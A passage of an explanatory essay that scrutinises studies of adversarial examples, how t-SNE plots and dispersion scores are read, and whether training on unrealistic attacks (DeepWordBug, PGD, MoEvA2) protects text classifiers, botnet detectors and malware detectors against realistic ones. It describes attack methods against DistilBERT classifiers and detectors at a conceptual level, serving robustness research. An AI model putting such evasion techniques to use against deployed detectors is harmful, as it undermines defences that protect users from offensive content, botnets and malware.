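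They repeated the test on 2,225 BBC news articles, using vectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Adding 220 central points roughly halved the plot's silhouette score, calculated with the articles' topics as cluster labels. Adding 1,100 remote outliers didn't degrade the clusters. The added points weren't adversarial examples, but an attack that pushed many reviews towards the middle of the latent space, between the two classes, might disrupt the plot similarly.

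### What a reader can rely on

t-SNE does preserve some information. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that it recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. This is the converse of what a reader of the plot wants to know. The theorem goes from clear clusters in the latent space to clear clusters on the page, whereas a reader starts with the page.

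Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, compared evaluations of several methods to find which tasks each suits. UMAP is a newer method that, like t-SNE, concentrates on keeping neighbours together. They concluded that t-SNE suits finding a point's neighbours, identifying clusters and spotting outliers. They judged it unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well classes are separated, since it tends to exaggerate the gaps between classes. For these tasks they recommend methods such as PCA that aim to preserve distances across the whole data set.

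Their verdict on outliers seems to conflict with Bergam and colleagues' theorem. The verdict rests largely on an experiment in which people picked out outliers more successfully on t-SNE and UMAP plots than on the alternatives. Both findings can be true, because a dot can be visibly outside every cluster even if its distance from them is wrong. The theorem is the better guide for measuring dispersion, which depends on distance.

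Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found t-SNE in 75 of them, often applied to tasks it doesn't suit. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE in biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers in these fields used dimensionality reduction plots both to explore data and to confirm what they already suspected, sometimes in ways that could lead to spurious interpretations.

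The plot also depends on the settings. In the Distill essay, changing the perplexity made a big difference in every example. Repeated runs with the same settings usually gave the same overall shape, but a few data sets produced markedly different plots. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some plots are extremely stable from run to run while fitting noise. Because rerunning the algorithm on identical data may not reveal this problem, the paper proposes adding small disturbances to the data before each run and comparing the results.

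A t-SNE plot doesn't show the decision boundary, because the standard algorithm places only the vectors it receives and has no formula for placing other points of the latent space. A white gap between dots with different predicted classes is therefore not the boundary, and an adversarial example at the edge of a group may be far from the boundary in the latent space. For the same reason, empty space on the plot doesn't correspond to uncovered latent space.

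Even if a t-SNE plot showed neighbourhoods accurately, it would not measure coverage, because coverage depends on a fixed radius r and t-SNE uses wider bandwidths in sparse regions. Two examples plotted close together may be 2 units apart in a dense region or 20 units apart in a sparse one. If a fast attack's points lie among a slow attack's points, the two attacks' examples are probably among each other's nearest available neighbours, but they may still be too far apart for training on one set to help against the other.

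### Variants that preserve density

*Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization* (Narayan, Berger and Cho, 2021) addresses a distortion of cluster size. In plots of gene activity in single cells, t-SNE and UMAP gave groups with many cells more space than the variety within those groups justified. In a plot of adversarial examples, this would favour an attack that succeeded more often, much as the sum of distances does. An attack with 900 near-identical examples could fill more of the plot than one with 100 varied ones.

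Narayan and colleagues modified both methods and called the results den-SNE and densMAP. In *densvis*, a software package that implements them, O'Callaghan, Narayan and Cho explain that the optimisation includes an extra term for the local density of points in the original space. In the two-neighbour example, the average distance to a neighbour, weighted by probability, is 1.18 in the tight version and 11.8 in the loose one. Standard t-SNE loses this difference because it keeps only the probabilities, which are identical in both versions. Adding a term for local density favours drawing the loose version larger.

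A density-preserving plot would thus complement a dispersion score better than ordinary t-SNE when two attacks form separate clusters. But it would still reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, and it would show no more of the decision boundary than t-SNE does.

### Counting overlaps, layer by layer

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, tried to replace visual judgement with a number. They wanted to know at which layer of an image classifier an adversarial image parts company with its original. For each layer, they ran t-SNE on the clean and altered images together and then applied a simple test to every pair:

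1. Measure the distance on the plot from the clean image to the nearest clean image of a different class.
2. Measure the distance on the plot from the clean image to its own adversarial version.
3. Count the pair as overlapping if the second distance is shorter than the first.

The metric is the share of pairs that overlap. An image and its adversarial version overlap if they are closer to each other than the image is to the nearest clean image of another class. If that nearest image is 4 units away, the pair overlaps when the adversarial version is 3 units away but not when it is 5 units away. Valentim and colleagues take a value near 1 as a sign that the layer is robust.

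The experiments tested two networks on CIFAR-10, both trained without any defence. One was designed by hand and had 28 convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The other, DENSER, had 10 and came from an automated search that imitates evolution. The test images were split in ten different ways, and the attack targeted the correctly classified images in each validation set of 5,000. It followed the network's gradients to find small pixel changes that increased the network's error. The t-SNE plots used a perplexity of 50.

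In the early layers of both networks, the metric was close to 1. In the hand-designed network, it fell sharply in the last group of layers, and by the end almost no pairs overlapped. When the attack limited the overall size of the change to an image, the hand-designed network's metric fell below 0.4 at the 23rd convolutional layer and stayed low, while DENSER's fell below 0.4 only at the last convolutional layer. When the attack limited the change to each pixel, DENSER's metric dropped at an early layer, returned almost to 1 and then fell to zero.

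The overall trend is credible, even though the metric uses distances that t-SNE distorts. In the final layers the classes form separate groups, and t-SNE tends to exaggerate the gaps between them. This lengthens the first distance in the test and makes an overlap easier to achieve, but the metric still fell almost to zero. Valentim and colleagues also cite earlier work that compared latent vectors without any plot and found that clean and adversarial images were similar in early layers and very different in the last one.

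The smaller differences are less reliable. Each layer has its own t-SNE plot and its own set of nearest images, so a value of 0.6 in one layer isn't directly comparable to 0.4 in the next. DENSER's temporary recovery could be real, since a later layer can bring two vectors back together, or it could be an artefact of one plot. Running the same three-step test on distances between the latent vectors themselves would help to settle this, and the definition doesn't require a plot.

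The metric also did not track robust accuracy. DENSER kept its pairs together for a larger share of its layers than the hand-designed network did, but the attacks reduced both networks' accuracy to nearly zero. The metric indicates where in a network the damage appears but does not measure how much there is. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one trained copy of each network, that they tried and failed to retrain the networks and reproduce the results, and that the method still needs testing on models built to be robust.

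The metric doesn't measure spread either. No pairs would overlap whether an attack moved every image to the same distant spot or scattered them over a hundred distant spots.

### Opposite readings of one picture

Valentim and colleagues treat separation between clean and adversarial images as a weakness of the classifier. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, use separation to strengthen attacks. They wanted adversarial images made with one model to fool other models too. They hypothesized that any model would have difficulty classifying an image pushed away from the typical images of its class, so they designed an attack that does this. On a score for detecting unusual inputs, their images moved further from the ordinary range than those of a standard attack. By their reasoning, a plot with the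 adversarial dots far from the clean ones is a sign of a strong attack.

However, separation can also help a defender, because a detector can flag adversarial examples by monitoring a layer where they gather away from clean inputs. Valentim and colleagues suggest using their metric to select layers for such defences. A value near zero would then identify a layer where the attack has done damage and where trying to detect it is promising.

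Overlap is equally ambiguous. In Valentim and colleagues' metric, an adversarial image that stays close to its own original counts in the classifier's favour. But Zhu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, by moving each image towards the typical images of the target class. In one example, the attack is meant to make a model mistake a tree frog for corn. If the attack works as intended, the frog's dot should lie among those of clean corn images, so overlap would show that the attacker had succeeded.

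These readings are compatible once the reader knows which clean inputs lie near the adversarial ones. If "faintly executed comedy" lies beside "poorly executed comedy", the edit has barely changed the layer's output. If it lies among favourable reviews, the attack has probably succeeded, and a detector that looks for unusual vectors is likely to miss it. Many plots use one colour for all clean inputs and another for all adversarial ones, so in both cases the reader sees only an adversarial dot surrounded by clean ones.

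## What did the study that paired the two diagnostics find for text classifiers?

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a text classifier on misspelled inputs would protect it against attacks that swap words for synonyms. It helped, but much less than training on synonym swaps did. They then used t-SNE plots and intra-cluster dispersion to look for the reason and concluded that the misspelled examples cover too little of the latent space. The result about protection is fairly solid, but the explanation is less so because the dispersion scores could differ for reasons unrelated to coverage.

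### The experiment

The classifiers were DistilBERT models, which are smaller versions of BERT, trained on three datasets. Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, Tweet Offensive contains tweets labelled offensive or non-offensive, and AG News contains news items in four categories. The texts are short, averaging about 18 words in Rotten Tomatoes and 39 in AG News.

The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which garbles characters and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which both replace words with synonyms but use different rules to choose which words to replace and in what order. To check whether these labels were fair, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the successful examples through a proofreading service. Correcting the spelling eliminated 87.4% of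 DeepWordBug's examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

The researchers trained three models on each dataset. The clean model trained for five epochs, or passes through the training data, on ordinary text. The other two trained for one epoch on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples, which came from DeepWordBug for one model and TextFooler for the other. The researchers then attacked all three models with TextFooler and PWWS, using 1,066 reviews, 1,324 tweets and 1,000 news items that the models had not trained on.

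| Dataset | Test | Clean model (%) | Hardened with DeepWordBug (%) | Hardened with TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Accuracy on ordinary text | 83.68 | 83.40 | 80.49 |
| | Robust accuracy, TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| | Robust accuracy, PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweet Offensive | Accuracy on ordinary text | 81.04 | 77.11 | 78.47 |
| | Robust accuracy, TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
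| | Robust accuracy, PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| AG News | Accuracy on ordinary text | 89.60 | 89.80 | 89.90 |
| | Robust accuracy, TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| | Robust accuracy, PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

Hardening with either DeepWordBug or TextFooler raised robust accuracy in every test, and TextFooler always raised it more. When TextFooler attacked the Tweet Offensive models, for instance, hardening with DeepWordBug's misspellings had added 7.6 percentage points, about 24% of the 31.7 points added by hardening with TextFooler. The share was 31% on Rotten Tomatoes and 12% on AG News. DeepWordBug's gain on AG News was 1.22 points, or about 11 of roughly 900 news items, so it could be chance.

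PWWS is a fairer comparison because neither hardened model had trained on its examples, although it resembles TextFooler far more than DeepWordBug. Against PWWS, training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave. Dyrmishi and colleagues summarise the text results as showing that unrealistic hardening leaves models up to 16.94% less robust. That figure is the gap in percentage points on Tweet Offensive under PWWS. Under TextFooler the gap is 24.01 points.

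None of these models is robust in absolute terms. TextFooler still fooled the Rotten Tomatoes model more than 80% of the time, even after that model had trained on TextFooler's examples. Hardening also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 points on Tweet Offensive after training on DeepWordBug, and by 3.2 points on Rotten Tomatoes after training on TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible, which is true for AG News but not for these two datasets.

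The experiment used a single model for each domain, as Dyrmishi (2024) acknowledges in *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, the doctoral thesis that includes it. The blog post *From Testing to Defenses* adds that the hardening strategy was also fixed, so the findings may not carry over to other architectures or hardening methods.

### Four times as many misspellings

DeepWordBug needs less time per example than TextFooler, so a defender could try to compensate by generating more examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the DeepWordBug training to 20 epochs, generating one example per training input in each adversarial epoch, which gave them roughly four times as many examples. Robust accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch, and on all three datasets it stayed below the level that TextFooler training had reached in five epochs.

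They took this as a hint that DeepWordBug's examples are confined to a limited area and that many of TextFooler's lie outside it. That may be right, but a plateau would also appear if the model was just learning to handle misspelled words. DistilBERT breaks "pKorly" into pieces, and training could teach it to treat those pieces as it treats "poorly", which would not help it with "faintly". More misspellings would then stop helping, however widely they were scattered in the latent space. Testing which explanation is right would require a second misspelling attack whose examples spread as widely as TextFooler's, but the text experiment had only one unrealistic attack.

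### What the plots looked like

For the plots, Dyrmishi and colleagues took the last-layer vectors of the original texts and the successful adversarial examples, reduced them to 30 dimensions with PCA and then applied t-SNE. They tried perplexities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and five random states. These changes stretched or rotated the plots but did not alter their main structures. They excluded AG News from this analysis because it has more than two classes, so there were four plots, one for each class of the other two datasets.

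In the plot for positive film reviews, most adversarial examples lie between the clusters of positive and negative originals. DeepWordBug's points form dense patches, while TextFooler's are more widely scattered. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's examples cover a larger part of the space, including parts that DeepWordBug's examples never reach, and say the other three plots support the same reading. They believe this difference in coverage is why DeepWordBug gives only limited protection.

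The plots provide some evidence. Both attacks appear in the same plot, and t-SNE is reasonably good at keeping neighbours together, so the patches suggest that many DeepWordBug examples have other DeepWordBug examples as their nearest neighbours. But the area of a patch is a poor guide to distances in the latent space, and an attack with more successes can look more widespread because it has more points in the plot.

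The repeated runs suggest that the patches don't depend on t-SNE's settings, but they don't show whether the patches would still appear if someone retrained the classifier or chose a different sample of reviews.

### The dispersion scores and the missing counts

Dyrmishi and colleagues report dispersion scores, which avoid the distortions of t-SNE. TextFooler has the higher score in all four comparisons, but the gap varies greatly. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published scores.

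| Dataset | Original class | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | TextFooler higher by | DeepWordBug examples per 100 from TextFooler that would produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Negative | 173,899 | 241,840 | 39.1% | 72 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Positive | 155,892 | 267,629 | 71.7% | 58 |
| Tweet Offensive | Offensive | 221,589 | 452,303 | 104.1% | 49 |
| Tweet Offensive | Non-offensive | 379,399 | 401,270 | 5.8% | 95 |

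Because the score is a sum, unequal numbers of successful examples could account for these gaps. If the two attacks' examples are, on average, equally far from their centroids, the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the counts. For positive reviews, 155,892 / 267,629 = 0.58, so the whole 71.7% gap would appear if DeepWordBug had 58 successes for every 100 of TextFooler's, even with both sets of examples equally spread out.

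TextFooler's success rates on the clean models follow from the robust accuracies. The Rotten Tomatoes model classified 892 of 1,066 reviews correctly (83.68%), and its robust accuracy of 5.49% corresponds to 49 of those 892. TextFooler therefore fooled the model on the other 843, or 94.5%. For Tweet Offensive, the same calculation gives 949 of 1,073 tweets, or 88.4%. Assuming TextFooler did equally well on both classes, counts alone would explain the four gaps if DeepWordBug succeeded on about 68% of negative reviews, 55% of positive reviews, 43% of offensive tweets and 84% of non-offensive tweets.

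The two figures for film reviews are believable for an attack that can only misspell words, but those for tweets are less so. Misspelling a swear word is an easy way to hide it, while misspelling a harmless word seldom makes a tweet look offensive, so DeepWordBug should do better on the offensive tweets. Counts may therefore explain much of the gap for film reviews but not the pattern for tweets. If DeepWordBug succeeded more often than these figures suggest, some of each gap reflects real differences in distance.

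Neither the paper by Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Dyrmishi's thesis reports DeepWordBug's success rate on the clean models or the number of examples behind each score. The paper links to a code repository, which may provide both figures. If it doesn't, anyone could rerun the attacks with TextAttack, the public software library used in the experiment, and divide each score by the number of examples.

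The scores are so large that the researchers probably squared the distances, unless they built the sentence vectors in some unusual way. TextFooler's two scores for Rotten Tomatoes add up to 509,469. Even if all of the roughly 8,500 training reviews had yielded a successful example, the average contribution would be about 60. DistilBERT normalises the vectors in its last layer, so a vector of 768 numbers has a length of about 28 before a learned rescaling, which doesn't usually lengthen it much. An average distance of 60 from the centroid is therefore implausible, but an average squared distance of 60 corresponds to a typical distance of a little under 8. If the distances were squared and the counts were equal, TextFooler's lead in typical distance would shrink to 18%, 31%, 43% and 3%.

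### Does the gap in spread match the gap in robustness?

DeepWordBug's hardening came closer to TextFooler's on Rotten Tomatoes than on Tweet Offensive, even though its dispersion was further behind on Rotten Tomatoes. Summed over the two classes, TextFooler's dispersion is 54% higher than DeepWordBug's on Rotten Tomatoes and 42% higher on Tweet Offensive. Against TextFooler attacks, DeepWordBug's hardening delivered 31% of the improvement that TextFooler's did on Rotten Tomatoes and 24% on Tweet Offensive. Against PWWS, the shares were 48% and 36%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if narrow spread holds DeepWordBug back, though two datasets are far too few to rule out that explanation.

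Comparing the two classes of tweets would better test whether spread determines how well hardening works. DeepWordBug's score nearly matches TextFooler's for non-offensive tweets but is less than half of it for offensive ones. If spread is what matters, training on DeepWordBug should protect non-offensive tweets almost as well as training on TextFooler does, but should do much worse on offensive tweets. Dyrmishi and colleagues report robust accuracy only for the two classes together, so their results don't show whether this happens.

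The researchers also left PWWS out of the diagnostics. Training on TextFooler protected the models against PWWS about as well as against TextFooler, and the researchers take this as a sign that protection carries over from one realistic attack to another. If coverage of the latent space is the reason, PWWS's examples should lie close to TextFooler's and further from DeepWordBug's. Running the diagnostics on PWWS would have tested this explanation directly, without requiring a new attack.

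### Similar directions and distances

Two other measurements in the same experiment suggest that the attacks are more alike than the dispersion scores imply. One is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two attacks move the same text's latent vector. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For DeepWordBug and TextFooler, it averaged 0.89 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.92 on Tweet Offensive, or angles of about 27 and 23 degrees.

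Dyrmishi and colleagues used aggressiveness to compare how far the attacks move a text. Aggressiveness is the distance from an original to its adversarial version, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. It averaged 0.90 for DeepWordBug and 0.84 for TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, and 0.78 and 0.80 on Tweet Offensive.

Together these averages give a rough idea of how close the two adversarial versions of one text are. If the nearest correctly classified example of the other class is 1 unit from a film review, the law of cosines puts the two versions about

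√(0.90² + 0.84² − 2 × 0.90 × 0.84 × 0.89) ≈ 0.41

units apart. The same calculation for tweets gives 0.32. The two versions are thus typically much closer to each other than either is to the original.

This is hard to reconcile with a large gap in dispersion. If each DeepWordBug example has a TextFooler example nearby, the two sets should have roughly the same spread, unless the distances between examples are small compared with the distance the attacks move them. The gap could also come from texts on which only TextFooler succeeded. These have no DeepWordBug version to compare, so they can't affect the cosine similarity, but they add to TextFooler's dispersion score. Computing both scores on the texts where both attacks succeeded would show which explanation is right.

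Dyrmishi and colleagues use the similar directions and distances to explain why DeepWordBug gives any protection, and the difference in spread to explain why it doesn't give more. Both explanations could be true, but with one unrealistic attack and a middling result, together they would fit almost any outcome between no and full protection.

High cosine similarity is also less informative than it seems. In the last layer of a two-class model, every successful attack on a positive review has to push its representation towards the negative side. Two successful attacks are therefore likely to move it in similar directions, however they change the words, so a low value would have been a more interesting finding.

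Spread became less prominent in how the researchers presented their work. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Dyrmishi and colleagues described t-SNE as a qualitative measure and left out the dispersion scores. They concluded that unrealistic examples help when their properties resemble those of realistic ones. Dyrmishi's thesis includes the dispersion scores, but in its conclusion Dyrmishi suggests cosine similarity and aggressiveness as potential factors and adds that they are not an exhaustive explanation.

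The thesis also mentions methods that the researchers tried but left out because they gave no meaningful results, including tests for whether a set of inputs differs from ordinary data. This means the published measures are partly the ones that happened to fit the hardening results, so the fit is weaker evidence than if the researchers had chosen the measures in advance.

### Do synonym swaps keep the meaning?

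TextFooler's examples might also spread out because some synonym swaps change a text's meaning. If a swap turns a hostile review into a lukewarm one, the review's latent vector should move, and the extra spread would then reflect the classifier working properly.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks that change words, including TextFooler and PWWS. The texts were film and service reviews, some from Rotten Tomatoes, and all the attacks had succeeded against DistilBERT models. In the first part of the survey, each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, seeing them one at a time.

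Participants disagreed with the dataset's labels on 28.14% of the altered texts. This is weaker evidence that synonym swaps change the meaning than it appears, because participants also disagreed on 11.22% of the unaltered texts and the rate varied widely between attacks. It was 44.6% for the two worst attacks, 25.2% for PWWS and 14.1% for TextFooler. The PWWS rate was significantly higher than the rate for unaltered texts, but the TextFooler rate was not.

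The objection is therefore weak for TextFooler, the only synonym attack with a dispersion score, but it isn't fully ruled out. The 14.1% comes from 192 judgements, so sampling error alone is about 5 points either way. A text can also keep its label while its meaning changes. Participants who saw TextFooler's versions next to the originals gave them an average of only 2.47 for preserving the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). A review that stays negative but changes its subject or tone could end up in a new part of the latent space without exposing a new weakness in the classifier.

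For PWWS, the survey instead casts doubt on the robust accuracies. If a swap really turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the test counts that label as an error. Training on TextFooler's examples teaches a model to keep its original label when words change. Part of that model's advantage under PWWS could therefore come from keeping the original label even when a change in meaning has made it wrong.

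The survey also casts doubt on whether the attacks classed as realistic produce realistic text. Participants thought that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered ones. TextFooler's examples may look odd to a person even if they get past a spelling checker.

The researchers did not include DeepWordBug among the nine attacks because they considered character changes too easy for people to spot. Misspellings probably preserve meaning better than synonyms do, since most readers will recognise "pKorly" as "poorly". If so, changes in meaning would increase TextFooler's dispersion but hardly affect DeepWordBug's, and a difference in dispersion between the two would partly reflect how much the meaning had changed for a human reader.

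## Did spread also explain the results for botnet and malware detectors?

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on detectors of botnet traffic and malware, but the spread of examples, which they used to explain their text results, does not account for either result. Training the botnet detector on an unrealistic attack whose examples formed tight clumps fully protected it against a realistic attack. Training the malware detector on an unrealistic attack with more scattered examples gave no protection. The researchers explained these results by the direction and distance that each attack moves an input and the features it changes.

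They reported no dispersion scores for either detector, so the only evidence about spread is how the t-SNE plots look. They also made all their measurements in the feature space, on the input vectors. They could have used latent vectors for the botnet detector, which was a neural network, but the malware detector was a random forest, which has no layers to take latent vectors from. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on how to classify a file. Each tree reaches its vote by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold.

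Distance in the feature space is a weak predictor of how a forest behaves. Multiplying one feature by 1,000 changes the distances between files, but a forest trained on the rescaled data would make the same predictions because its thresholds for that feature would also be multiplied by 1,000.

### Botnet traffic: tight clumps, full protection

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The detector looks for botnet traffic in summaries of network connections, such as the number of packets and bytes sent. These numbers constrain one another, because every packet has a minimum size and sending more packets always changes the number of bytes.

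Both attacks use the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. PGD (projected gradient descent), the unrealistic attack, takes repeated small steps towards the wrong answer and ignores the constraints. FENCE, the realistic attack, changes the feature with the largest gradient and then recalculates the features linked to it so that the constraints still hold. When checked against a list of constraints, all the FENCE examples passed and all the PGD examples failed.

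The researchers used three sets of recorded traffic, named Neris, Rbot and Virut after the botnets in them. They adversarially trained the detector for ten epochs, with five attack steps per example, and then attacked it with 100 steps of FENCE. They altered only botnet traffic, because a criminal wants it to pass as normal and has no reason to make normal traffic look like a botnet's.

| Dataset | Test | Unhardened (%) | Hardened with PGD (%) | Hardened with FENCE (%) |
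|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | ROC AUC | 97.54 | 97.30 | 96.61 |
| | Robust accuracy, FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot | ROC AUC | 63.52 | 63.52 | 59.64 |
| | Robust accuracy, FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut | ROC AUC | 79.96 | 78.75 | 71.91 |
| | Robust accuracy, FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |

ROC AUC, measured here on unaltered traffic, is the chance that the detector scores a random botnet sample higher than a random normal one, so guessing would get 50%. PGD hardening preserved ROC AUC better than FENCE hardening did on all three datasets.

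Most of the evidence comes from Neris, because the unhardened detectors for Rbot and Virut already resisted most FENCE attacks. The unhardened Rbot detector was also not much better than guessing.

A perfect score also needs checking for false alarms. The robust accuracy here counts only botnet traffic, so a detector that labelled all traffic as botnet would score 100%. ROC AUC might not reveal this, because it depends on how the detector ranks samples, not on the threshold for raising an alarm. Training may also have flattened the gradients that FENCE relies on without removing the detector's weakness. An attack that doesn't use gradients could test for that.

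In the t-SNE plot for Neris, the examples from each attack formed compact "islands". The PGD and FENCE islands were always separate, but changing the perplexity or the random state changed the distance between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues took the islands as a sign that each attack targets a single blind spot. They acknowledged that the plot couldn't show whether the two blind spots were close to each other. It also can't show how compact the islands are, since t-SNE can draw narrow and wide clusters at the same size.

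If the islands really are compact, PGD's examples didn't need a wide spread to protect the detector. Coverage may still matter, because the vulnerable region could be small enough for a few tightly grouped examples to cover.

### Direction and the shared feature

The researchers said PGD succeeded because its examples follow the same direction as FENCE's and are "similarly aggressive", and because both attacks make their largest change to the same feature.

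There is strong evidence that the two attacks' changes pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.88 on Neris (an angle of about 28 degrees), 0.97 on Rbot (about 14 degrees) and 0.90 on Virut (about 26 degrees).

The shared feature is the number of bytes sent from port 443, the port that encrypted web traffic normally uses. PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, but nearly all of the changes were small. FENCE left most features unchanged and substantially changed only two. Both attacks changed the port 443 feature the most, and Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that it is the main factor in getting botnet traffic classified as normal.

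These two findings overlap, because a large change to one shared feature produces a high cosine similarity by itself. Suppose both attacks raise the port 443 feature by 10 units and also change other features by a total distance of 3.7 units, in directions that have nothing to do with each other. The cosine similarity is then

10² / (10² + 3.7²) ≈ 0.88,

the same as on Neris. The similar directions may therefore just reflect the port 443 feature. A direct test would be to harden the detector with a version of PGD that can't change this feature. If protection against FENCE disappeared, the researchers' explanation would be much more convincing.

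### Were PGD and FENCE similarly aggressive?

The claim about aggressiveness, the relative distance that an attack moves an input, doesn't fit the published figures.

| Dataset | PGD | FENCE | FENCE divided by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.12 | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| Rbot | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Virut | 0.13 | 0.54 | 4.2 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues called the attacks similar because the differences, 0.37, 0.03 and 0.41, are low. But the difference on Neris is three times PGD's score. In their conference slides, they used the ratio instead, which averages 3.24 for botnets and 1.04 for text. The text attacks were thus much more alike in aggressiveness than the botnet attacks, yet hardening with the unrealistic text attack gave only partial protection.

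PGD's low scores have a simple cause. The researchers modified it to stop as soon as the prediction flipped, so its examples should lie only just past the decision boundary. On Neris, the same calculation that put the two versions of a film review 0.41 units apart gives

√(0.12² + 0.49² − 2 × 0.12 × 0.49 × 0.88) ≈ 0.39.

A typical PGD example is therefore 0.12 units from its original and 0.39 units from the matching FENCE example, where 1 unit is the distance to the nearest correctly classified normal sample. Training on PGD's examples still protected the detector, even though they were not especially close to FENCE's.

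This may happen because adversarial training generates new examples as the model changes. Once training has pushed the boundary past the current PGD examples, PGD has to move examples further to flip the prediction, up to the limit set by the researchers. Over ten epochs, the detector could train on examples much further from the originals than those that fool the unhardened model. A measurement on the unhardened model would not include these later examples.

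### Malware: more scattered examples, no protection

The malware experiment used Windows program files. AIMED, the realistic attack, edits the file itself with a genetic algorithm, which produces variants and builds on the best ones. It favours variants that still work, evade the detector and resemble the original. An isolated test machine runs each variant to check that it works before the detector receives its features.

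The researchers compared AIMED with three attacks that change only the feature vector:

- PGD again ignored all constraints, and none of its examples satisfied them.
- MoEvA2 uses a genetic algorithm that tries to satisfy the constraints, and all its examples did. One constraint is that the number of individual imports marked as present can't exceed the file's total number of imports.
- U-MoEvA2 is the same attack with the constraints removed, and 2% of its examples satisfied them.

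Dyrmishi and colleagues classed all three as unrealistic because there is no reliable way to turn an altered feature vector back into a working file. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so they ran PGD on a neural network with similar performance and used the resulting examples to retrain the forest.

Each attack started from the same 1,500 malware files. For each attack, the researchers added the adversarial examples it produced to the training data, retrained the forest and tested it against AIMED.

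| Retrained with | Robust accuracy, AIMED (%) | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Accuracy on unaltered files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 76.25 | none | 90.60 |
| AIMED | 95.24 | +18.99 | 91.20 |
| PGD | 76.83 | +0.58 | 90.60 |
| MoEvA2 | 75.75 | −0.50 | 90.60 |
| U-MoEvA2 | 75.35 | −0.90 | 90.71 |

None of the unrealistic attacks made a meaningful difference. The test set for the unhardened model had 1,069 malware files, so a gain of 0.58 percentage points would be about six files. Generating 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 didn't help either. Dyrmishi concluded in the thesis that if a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, no larger number will. That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments only increased the number of examples fourfold.

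In the t-SNE plot, PGD's and U-MoEvA2's examples each formed two main clusters. MoEvA2's were more spread out, and AIMED's covered the largest area, mostly following the pattern of the harmless files. Retraining with MoEvA2 gave a robust accuracy about one point lower than retraining with PGD, a difference that is probably due to chance. If spread determined protection, MoEvA2 should have done better than PGD.

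AIMED's examples had the widest spread on the plot, and training on them gave the best result, as we would expect if spread explained the results. However, the test also used AIMED, so training on its examples would probably have helped regardless of their spread.

The apparent spread of MoEvA2's examples may also come mostly from the original files. Its aggressiveness averaged 0.02, so a typical example moved only about 2% of the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file. If the originals were widely scattered, examples this close to them would be scattered too. Comparing the dispersion of the altered and original files would show how much spread the attack added.

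### Which features each attack changed

The features that each attack changed suggest a more concrete reason for the failure. All but 141 of the detector's 24,222 features could be modified, and PGD changed nearly all of them. MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2 changed only a group of features at the end of the list, which describe how often each byte value occurs in the file. AIMED changed byte frequencies and also many features in the first half of the list, which mostly record the system functions that a program imports. It changed 350 features in more than half of its examples, and 266 of those in every example.

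MoEvA2's examples could therefore be spread widely across the byte-frequency features but still not cover the vulnerable region, because they don't include the changes to imports that AIMED makes.

PGD did change the import features, but probably by too little to matter. Its largest total change stopped growing once the researchers raised the limit to 0.1, so no single feature can have changed by more than 0.1. Many import features are 0 if a function is absent and 1 if it is present. A tree would normally place its threshold between the two, often halfway, and would treat 0.1 as 0. If the researchers used this coding, PGD couldn't have given the forest an example of a file with an extra import.

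### The mean of 42.26

Dyrmishi and colleagues explained the malware result by differences in direction and aggressiveness. For each of the three unrealistic attacks, the cosine similarity with AIMED had a mean of 0.39 (an angle of about 67 degrees) and a standard deviation of 0.17. Such close agreement is odd, because PGD changed nearly every feature while the other two attacks changed only byte frequencies, and the figures are worth checking against the original data.

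AIMED's mean aggressiveness was 42.26, compared with 0.02 for PGD and MoEvA2 and 0.01 for U-MoEvA2. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, but Dyrmishi's thesis lists the same figure for AIMED.

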